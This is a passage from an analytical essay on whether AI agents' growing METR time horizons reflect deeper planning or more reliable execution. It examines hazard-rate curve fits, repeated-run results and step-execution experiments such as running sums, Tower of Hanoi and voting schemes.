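If models had become better planners in general, their gains should carry over to work outside METR's suite, but they do so unevenly. In its note, METR reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer through its graphical interface are 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would shrink from 5.3 hours to between three and eight minutes. METR mentions poor perception as one reason. A model that misreads the screen will fail however carefully it has planned, so a short horizon need not indicate shallow planning, and better perception could lengthen the horizon without any change in planning depth.

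METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that performance also drops substantially when the score reflects the quality of the whole result and not just whether it passes the automatic tests.

Holistic scoring penalises some faults that have nothing to do with planning. Code can pass every test but lack documentation, which an agent could have added in ten minutes at the end if told to. Other faults come from early decisions. A program might work correctly but have a structure that makes the next feature very hard to add, and the agent would have to rebuild much of it to fix that. The drop in scores combines both kinds of fault, but reviewers could separate them by recording how much finished work the agent would have to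 redo to fix each one. If a large share of the faults needed extensive rework, that would point to weak planning rather than missing instructions or carelessness.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement and give no quick feedback. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Models seem to have improved over the year, but they still seem to succeed less consistently on these tasks than on coding tasks.

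METR found that models fell short of people both at designing evaluations and at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation takes foresight, because the designer has to anticipate how models will behave months later, for example whether they will find a shortcut or whether the test will soon be too easy. Weak results on that task alone would be decent evidence that models plan poorly. But scoring an argument involves hardly any planning, because the model only reads a text, weighs it and gives a number. The weakness in both tasks probably has a common cause, and shallow planning is unlikely to be it. More likely, models have had little practice at judgements whose quality no program can check.

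Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for this reading. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused training because software can easily check the answers. In a setup without external tools, which recent training hadn't focused on, it did not find the same acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, though it had too little earlier data there to be confident. A general gain in foresight should also have helped with work that is hard to check. But the pattern would look the same if training had taught models to plan deeply only in code.

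Ordinary work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its general index of capabilities. Newsroom America mentions a similar finding from OpenAI, whose models do worse on tasks that its employees assign than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts horizons extrapolated from METR's data at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for 80% success. Workplace tasks differ from benchmark tasks in several ways, including unstated preferences, years of background knowledge and colleagues to consult, so none of these comparisons separates the effect of a bad early decision from the effect of not knowing the employer's preferences.

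### Tasks chosen by researchers

METR built its suite to capture skills that matter in research and software engineering. Those skills overlap with the largest category of agent purchases, but the suite omits nearly all of the reports, checklists and presentations that make up much of the newer office work. Within software, METR doesn't choose tasks in proportion to what companies spend on them. If a suite contained many security puzzles that few customers would buy and hardly any routine maintenance, a rising horizon would still reflect real progress on those puzzles.

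Expectations about AI progress also influence which tasks are chosen. According to METR's note, the tasks made for the benchmark are mostly ones that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. This keeps the benchmark useful, but it may leave out kinds of work on which nobody expects progress soon. Automatic scoring narrows the selection further, towards the kind of task developers train their models on most. We would expect growth on such tasks if commercial demand for coding agents steered training, but we would expect it equally if AI companies mainly wanted to automate their own research, so the chart can't distinguish between these explanations.

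Buyers also need different levels of reliability. A 50% success rate may be fine for a job that takes a minute to check and is easy to rerun. Other work needs 99% success, and the note estimates that to measure this, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task length, nearly ten times the total number of tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the supervision, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

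SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs with their real prices, gives some idea of how models perform on tasks set by buyers. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although models should fail more often on expensive jobs if longer jobs cost more and are harder for AI. METR's note leaves the reason open. Prices may reflect urgency, or a client's poor guess at the amount of work, as much as hours of labour. It is also possible that task length predicts success well on the problems METR selects but poorly on the ones people pay to have solved.

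## What success rates by task length imply about the causes of failure

Success falls as task length rises on METR's own tasks, unlike on the priced jobs in SWE-Lancer. How fast it falls is a clue to why agents fail. Success should follow one kind of curve if every further step is another chance to slip, and might follow another if some tasks contain something the agent can't do. Several people have fitted such curves to METR's data, but the causes are hard to distinguish, largely because the curves look so alike.

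### A chain of steps

The simplest account is the chain behind the reliability explanation, in which an agent that can't repair errors has a chance pᵗ of completing t steps. To find the length at which it finishes with probability s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms, which gives

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
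| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

When the error rate per step is small, ln(p) is approximately minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If training removes a fixed fraction of the remaining errors every month, horizons will grow exponentially, as they do on METR's chart. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate were 1% per step, the rise from its 60-minute horizon to Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours would need the rate to fall to 0.19%, a difference that would be hard to notice by watching single steps.

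This calculation doesn't require planning, so an agent with a planning depth of zero would show the same growth on the file upgrade. But the calculation doesn't exclude planning either, since a bad design decision is also a failed step.

It assumes an equal risk of failure at every step, which is wrong for the data store. In an invented example, an agent might divide the records correctly half the time and get each of 500 other steps right with probability 99.9%. It would then finish 30% of its attempts. Cutting the error rate on those 500 steps to a tenth would raise that to 48%, and eliminating the errors would raise it only to 50%. Choosing the right division 90% of the time, with the original error rate on the other steps, would raise it from 30% to 55%. So more reliable steps could account for METR's whole trend only if few of METR's tasks resemble the data store, or if agents already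 make choices like this one well.

### A constant risk per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the chain idea to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given no failure so far. If it has the same value λ throughout, the chance of completing a task of length t is

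S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is the law of radioactive decay, and an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, ln(2)/λ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in METR's original data corresponds to a failure risk of about 1.2% per minute of human work. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

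Ord found that this curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others, even though it has one free parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must pass, and that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. That would support the explanation that agents can complete longer tasks because they have become more reliable.

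If agents fail at a constant rate, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But in METR's original study, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons across models. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate based on the 50% horizon would predict.

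### Why the risk seems to fall

The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, lets the hazard rate change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^k)

Here τ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and k determines how the hazard rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/k), so a ratio of one fifth implies k = ln(0.322)/ln(0.2), or about 0.7.

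Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's results and found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For the human professionals it was 0.37. Ord was convinced by how consistently k fell below 1, and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. Hamilton and Ord both observe that better models have a lower risk overall but not a lower k.

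Hamilton suggests that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go, and that people do this much better. The data don't establish this. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the curves compare different tasks of different lengths, so they don't show when an agent went wrong during an attempt. A k below 1 means only that success falls less as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate predicts, which can happen for several reasons.

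Recovery from errors can make success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant error rate predicts, but only if recovery improves during the task. If an agent slips on 1% of steps and always repairs 80% of its slips, its effective error rate is 0.2% at every step. It can complete tasks five times longer at the same success rate, but its success rate still falls with length as a constant error rate predicts. Suppose instead that the agent repairs half its slips in the first 100 steps and 90% of them afterwards, once it knows the project and has written some tests. It then completes 61% of 100-step tasks and 55% of 200-step tasks, whereas a constant error rate would give 37% at 200 steps. Recovery may well improve like this in debugging, although Sinha and colleagues measured per-step accuracy that declines during a task, which would make success rates fall faster than a constant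 error rate predicts.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same result without any recovery, as Ord had already pointed out in a footnote. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per step and half carry a 2% risk. The average success rate is 59% at 70 steps, 46% at 140 and 38% at 280. If every task had the same constant risk, a 59% success rate at 70 steps would fall to 35% at 140 and 12% at 280. The mixed average falls more slowly, even though the risk within each task is constant, because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by 140 steps and the remaining successes are almost all on easy ones.

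Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual professionals' times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some tasks labelled as eight hours therefore take only three, and agents succeed at them more often than they would at true eight-hour tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the uncorrected horizons were about 70 minutes at 80% success and 12 hours at 50%. The ratio of 0.10 corresponds to a k of about 0.5. METR's rough correction for noise changes the horizons to 76 minutes and 7.6 hours, which raises k to about 0.63.

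Odd failures on very easy tasks have an even larger effect. METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. That moves k to about 0.75. Because k is so sensitive to failures on short tasks, it is poor evidence about how an agent behaves several hours into a project.

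The human figure has a similar problem. The professionals succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may well be better at repairing earlier mistakes. But METR pooled people of different ability, and Ord notes that such a pool will show a falling hazard rate even if each person's rate is constant.

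The data also don't establish that the Weibull curve is the right one. Hamilton found that it fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for seven others. The two curves nearly coincide around 50% success but diverge at high and low success rates. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, so the choice between them matters to a company that needs 99% reliability.

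### Length as a sign of difficulty

In all of these models, a long task is dangerous because there is more of it. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers an alternative in which a long task is dangerous because it is more likely to contain one very hard part. (Bradley–Terry scores rate the players in contests such as chess, where the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds of one beating the other.)

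The model works like a lottery. A task draws n_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the agent draws n_M random numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the n_T + n_M numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, so the chance of success is

P = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to human time, this is exactly METR's logistic curve, with the slope fixed at 1 when time is in natural logarithms. In METR's original data, Hilton found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, mostly a little below 1, as expected given noise in the human times. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be a quarter of the 50% horizon, because an agent has an 80% chance of success when n_T is a quarter of n_M.

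| Prediction or measurement | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Predicted: constant hazard rate | 0.32 |
| Predicted: hardest subtask decides | 0.25 |
| Predicted: Weibull curve with k = 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Measured: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 |
| Measured: METR's original study overall | about 0.2 |
| Measured: Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.10 |
| Measured: Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for noise | 0.17 |

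The hardest-subtask model does slightly better here than the constant-rate model, but the difference could be noise. Hilton considers both incomplete, because the constant-rate model leaves out recovery from small errors and the hardest-subtask model leaves out failures on easier subtasks. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face every subtask in turn, each with its own chance of success. That version includes both models as special cases, but METR's data are probably too noisy to estimate its extra parameters.

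In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with short programs. They sorted the problems into six groups by the times of the fastest human solvers and fitted Ord's constant-rate curve to the success rates. Across 22 model configurations, the curve typically explained 92% of the variation between groups, and for GPT-5.4 it explained 99%. Yet solving a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical reduction, after which few steps remain that could fail. Success can therefore decay exponentially with human time even when tasks don't involve a long chain of steps. Six points per model are not many, but this result removes much of the support that Ord's good fit gave to the chain-of-steps explanation.

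Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat across METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Suppose an agent passes 90% of two-minute tasks. A constant hazard rate predicts that it will pass 21% of 30-minute tasks, which are 15 times as long, and the hardest-subtask model predicts 38%. If difficulty is nearly flat, it should pass close to 90%. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, so length is still a useful guide to difficulty over the whole suite. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated an ability score for each AI system, and the rescaled scores nearly matched METR's horizons. One can therefore describe METR's trend as agents completing increasingly difficult tasks, without mentioning length.

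Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than typical for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times longer. A statistician who works with METR replied that this spread includes errors in the estimated human times, so the true figure is probably smaller.

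Subject matter explains some of the drop in success rates on longer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at tasks of two to four hours. A constant hazard rate would have predicted about 36% for the longer group. That group contained only six tasks, most of them hacking contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its models on hacking. If so, the drop at two hours has nothing to do with the number of steps or how far off their consequences are.

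The chain formula also fits an agent that never fails at random during an attempt. Suppose tasks draw their requirements from a large pool, and the agent can always meet 98% of them and never the other 2%. It will complete about half of the tasks that have 34 requirements. Across many tasks, its success rate falls with length along the same curve as that of an agent that randomly fails 2% of its steps. If training closes half of the gaps in what the agent can do, its horizon doubles. Planning may still matter, since producing a workable plan may be one of the requirements, and perhaps a harder one to meet in longer tasks. The two kinds of agent differ only when they retry the same task, because an agent that failed at random may succeed the second time, while an agent with a gap will fail at the same place.

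### Tasks that always succeed or always fail

METR normally runs its agents six times on each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on about another third. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, so these tasks were close to the length at which it was expected to succeed half the time. Because they come from repeated attempts, these results are better evidence about the cause of failure than the curves are.

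If every attempt at such a task had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would succeed on one task in 64 and all six would fail on another one in 64, so they would have the same outcome on about 3% of tasks. The observed share was about two-thirds.

The thirds may each represent only four or five tasks, because METR's original suite had just 14 tasks of one to four hours. But if attempts were independent, we would expect them to agree on fewer than one of the 14. The same pattern appears in the much larger set of results from 26 AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous if the fitted curve gave the right chance of success for every task and all runs were independent. The actual share was 83%. Even the expected share is high because most tasks are far too easy or far too hard for any given system.

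The lottery model can't easily produce this either. It seems natural to assume that each task's hardest subtask stays the same from run to run and only the agent's numbers are redrawn. For tasks at the 50% horizon, the chance of success is then spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The agent would succeed in all six runs on one task in seven, and fail in all six on another one in seven. One in seven is much closer to what METR saw than one in 64, but still less than half of it. For GPT-5, the combination of agent and task seems to mostly determine the outcome before the run begins.

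Slips could still explain METR's results if their rate differs enough between tasks. Suppose two tasks each take 100 steps. If the risk of a slip is 0.1% per step on the first task, an agent finishes 90% of its attempts and has a 55% chance of six successes in a row. If the risk is 3% per step on the second, it finishes about 5% of its attempts and has a 75% chance of six failures in a row. A few tasks like these would give results much like METR's. But the agent would then be erring thirty times as often on the second task, probably because its steps are harder. Accidents that are equally likely on all tasks of the same length can't be the main cause of failure, though they may decide many of the runs in the remaining third of tasks, where results were mixed.

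An agent can fail a task every time for reasons other than a lack of foresight. An agent that always divides the records by customer, because that is the obvious choice, will fail the data store task six times out of six. But so will an agent that has never seen the file format it needs to read, or whose harness lacks the right tool, or whose correct answers are rejected because of a bug in the scoring program. The successes are also ambiguous, since GPT-5 may be recalling a good design instead of working one out.

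Reading the failed attempts would narrow down the cause in a way that counting passes and fails can't. If the six failures have nothing in common, the agent is probably making mistakes at a high rate. If they all get stuck on the same bug, it lacks a skill. If they all rest on the same early decision and the work after it was competent, poor planning is a plausible cause, but so is not knowing how such decisions usually turn out.

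### Four causes and one curve

Changes in the curves over the years might still help identify the cause of failure. If the hazard rate falls by the same factor at every length, the horizons at all success rates grow by that factor. Ord adds in the online version of his essay that this is the only way for them all to grow equally. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If deeper planning had been the main source of progress, and if damaging early choices are more common in longer tasks, success on long tasks should have improved more than success on short ones. The 50% horizon would then have grown faster than the 80% horizon, but up to early 2025 it hadn't.

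This counts a little against planning, but both horizons come from the same fitted curve, and the later data are hard to interpret. Opus 4.6's ratio of 0.10 looks like the widening that better planning would produce, but it could also come from failures on very short tasks. When METR gave every AI system the same slope, its model predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than it did with separate slopes. The differences in slope between AI systems, including any due to planning, are apparently too small or too noisy to be worth estimating.

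Changing the harness can shift the curve as much as changing the model, so the curve alone may not show which one changed. In Holmes and Schmitt's data, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 0.56 hours on its own and 1.44 hours inside a solving loop that could include retries, tools and repeated decomposition of the problem. For Grok 4 Fast, the horizon rose from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. The number of attempts and other details also differed, so the loops may not account for all of the increase.

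*How to game the METR plot* reconstructs the trend in horizons from each model's overall success rate, the list of task lengths and an assumed slope, so the trend doesn't depend on which tasks an agent passes. An agent could pass more tasks because it became more reliable, learned to get past harder bugs, looked further ahead or received a better harness. Whatever the cause, the same increase in passes would give the same increase in the reconstructed horizon. Repeated runs do show that uniform bad luck is not the main obstacle. Separating the remaining causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed, for instance by giving the agent the plan.

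## Experiments that supply the plan and lengthen the task

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple task that required no planning, so failures couldn't come from a lack of foresight. They made the task longer and longer and recorded when the models went wrong.

### A running sum

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to the total so far and replies with the new total. In the researchers' sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so if the first turn gives these two words, the correct answer is 57. If the next turn gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the correct answer is −39.

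Suppose the model answers −29 in the second turn and 36 in the third. It has added correctly in the third turn, so that turn counts as correct under the researchers' measure of turn accuracy. Under their stricter measure, task accuracy, the run counts as failed from the second turn onwards.

In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families got one word per turn and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones could also do a single step and every model was given the same plan.

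The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models seem to have difficulty carrying a value forward while doing something else.

### Errors in the record

Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, possibly just because the record was getting longer. To test this, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was fully correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to perfect. But both large and small models did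 worse as the share of errors in the record rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the likeliest way tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking mode on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to answer correctly instead of continuing the pattern, or because they couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns and so started each turn afresh. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

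A year later, Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied Qwen3-8B on a 400-step bookkeeping task, again without reasoning. The task included numbering the records, which the model did without error in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the record to 10 more than the true value, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the last correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. A harness that stores such values outside the model could supply this reminder, so fairly simple software may also provide part of the gain in task length that reasoning brings.

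The running total exists only in the record, so correcting the record fixes it. In most paid work, the agent must also undo what it did, such as by canceling a booking at the wrong venue. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The models got 66% of the next few entries right when given a truthful note about the mistake, compared with 51% when given an empty note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the record to show the correct value being entered, but left the wrong one in the grid, the share fell from 50% to 44%. These newer models apparently use the record to work out what remains to be done, so a false record misleads them even when it contains the right answer.

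Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. Some annotations describe plans that earlier errors had made long or illogical. A reader who sees only the end of a run may well mistake the effects of an earlier execution error for bad planning.

### How many steps in one turn

In another experiment, the models got the whole list of words at once. The researchers looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

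If every step carries the same risk of error, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 2,000. All the models had the same plan, yet GPT-5 lasted five times as long as its nearest rival. This is consistent with more reliable steps lengthening tasks without deeper planning, but it doesn't show how much of METR's trend came about this way. Because a model could in principle add many numbers in a list in parallel, the researchers repeated the test with multiplication of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. They again found that reasoning greatly increased the length of the tasks models could do.

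These figures are from 2025, and both leading models have since had several successors. A later, different test suggests that execution has improved considerably, even in a fairly small model. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a short code. The procedure takes 196 tool calls in a fixed order. The model must carry four long numbers from each call to the next, and one wrong digit ruins the result. It returned the correct code in most of the runs it completed. A success rate above 50% over 196 calls implies an average accuracy of more than 99.6% per call.

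### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Three months before the running-sum experiment, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail on puzzles beyond a certain size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy fell to almost nothing at around eight. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size.

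The Apple researchers concluded that these models lack "generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". Sinha and colleagues pointed out that in the same runs the models follow the correct method for many moves before they go wrong, and concluded that the models already have the plan but fail while carrying it out. That would explain why supplying the method didn't help.

The chain formula implies that even a small, constant error rate could produce such a collapse, for example if a model knows the method perfectly but makes an irreparable mistake on 1% of its moves.

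| Disks | Moves required | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Half of all first errors would come within 69 moves, however many disks there are. Shojaee and colleagues report first errors at around move 40 with eight disks and move 100 with ten, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. But the calculation doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the larger puzzles.

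*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised other objections within days. Long solutions approach the limit on how much a model can write, and some outputs included a note that the list of moves was being cut short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the test scored the models as failing.

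The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops the impossible cases. The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the output limit, and stopping early to save space would not explain an illegal move at move 40. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks.

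The program is good evidence that the models know the method, but a player who knows the standard method can choose each move from the current position without looking ahead. Success or failure at the Tower of Hanoi is therefore rather weak evidence about a model's planning depth.

River Crossing better supports the planning interpretation. In the Apple experiments, models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically went wrong around the fourth. Accumulated slips can hardly explain a failure that early. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen few solutions to this puzzle in training, which would make it a test of search instead of recall. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the small cases and one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three,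 where very few sequences of moves are legal. These shorter puzzles were harder, probably because the player has to find one of those few sequences, whereas the larger boat lets the player repeat a routine.

### A million checked steps

If slips are the problem, a system can check each step before taking the next. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

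Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the solution method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The prompt omits the rest of the history, so old errors can't influence the reply. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because the researchers had found that such replies often come from confused reasoning.

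The system then takes a vote. It collects separate replies to the same prompt until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If the first five valid replies are right, right, wrong, right, right, the correct move leads by four to one and wins. If each reply is correct with probability p and the errors all agree on a single wrong answer, which is the worst case, then a required lead of k votes gives the correct answer with probability

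P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps, which gives about a 99.9% chance of finishing a million steps without error. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand errors on average. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a slightly larger lead.

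The system finished the puzzle without error. In the data from METR and others, no model of that period comes near a million consecutive steps, so the result shows how much splitting and checking can add without changing the model. But this works only if someone supplies the method and defines the steps, and if the correct answer is the model's most frequent one at every step.

The second condition can fail even when most steps are easy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of counters swap places along a line, and again put the full solution method in the prompt. Most moves were easy, but the models got a few positions wrong more than half the time. At such positions, more voting makes an error more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time, it has a 23% chance of choosing correctly with a required lead of three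 votes, and less than 2% with a lead of ten.

Their remedy is a short lookahead. When the replies disagree, the model works out the next eight moves instead of one, from both the current position and the one before it, and the system takes the move that these sequences support. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice the mistake. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with each method.

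| Counters of each colour | Moves required | Voting only | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 always failed at 15 counters and nearly always succeeded at 16, so the task's length clearly didn't cause the failures. The lookahead results also make it harder to separate planning from execution, because the model already had the plan but followed it much better when it simulated a few moves ahead. A developer who only wants reliable execution might therefore end up paying for some shallow lookahead, but only at the steps where replies differ.

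### Do paid tasks arrive with a plan?

Pushkin and Abbé write that in many real applications, including rewriting software and using tools, the overall plan is "often trivial or explicitly provided", but they offer no measurements to support this. Their claim fits the file upgrade well, where the customer can write the plan in a sentence and a test checks each file. Some office work is similar. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a tax task that always consists of the same five subtasks, however many model calls they are split across. An agent that gets each subtask right 99% of the time, independently of the others, handles 95% of cases correctly without doing any planning of its own.

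In the data store job, the agent is given a goal but no plan for dividing the records, and voting would not help it choose one. If dividing them by customer is a mistake but seems obvious to the model, every reply will propose it and the vote will be unanimous. Even Pushkin and Abbé's lookahead method would miss the mistake, because it starts only when replies disagree.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes similar failures in realistic workflows. An agent picks the wrong column of a table or misdiagnoses a fault, treats the result as correct in later steps, and patches local problems without rechecking its original assumption. If the diagnosis is wrong, the repair will be wrong however many later steps the agent executes correctly. Agents also seem poor at noticing such errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents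 rarely caught their own mistakes and often failed to recover from the first one.

Commercial agents also differ from these experiments in having tools. A coding agent that has to add 2,000 numbers will write a short program, as Lawsen's models did for the Tower of Hanoi, and a computer will run it without error. For work that a program can do exactly, tools remove most of the problem that Sinha and colleagues measured. The problem remains for steps that require some understanding of language or context, such as deciding whether each of 400 complaints concerns a late delivery. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and point out that in real jobs there is often more than one correct plan and agents benefit from repairing their mistakes.

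Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split into easy enough steps, or whose split would take too much computation to find. In a preliminary extension, their system also used models to propose splits and vote on them, and it did well at multiplying large numbers, where it can check a proposed split by simple arithmetic. To find out how much the plan matters in paid work, a company could have an experienced engineer write plans for half of its jobs and give the agent only the goal for the rest. If the agent did equally well on both halves, either the work needed little planning or the agent was already planning well enough, and only the first would mean that customers were paying for execution alone.

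## Experiments that measure or change how far models look ahead

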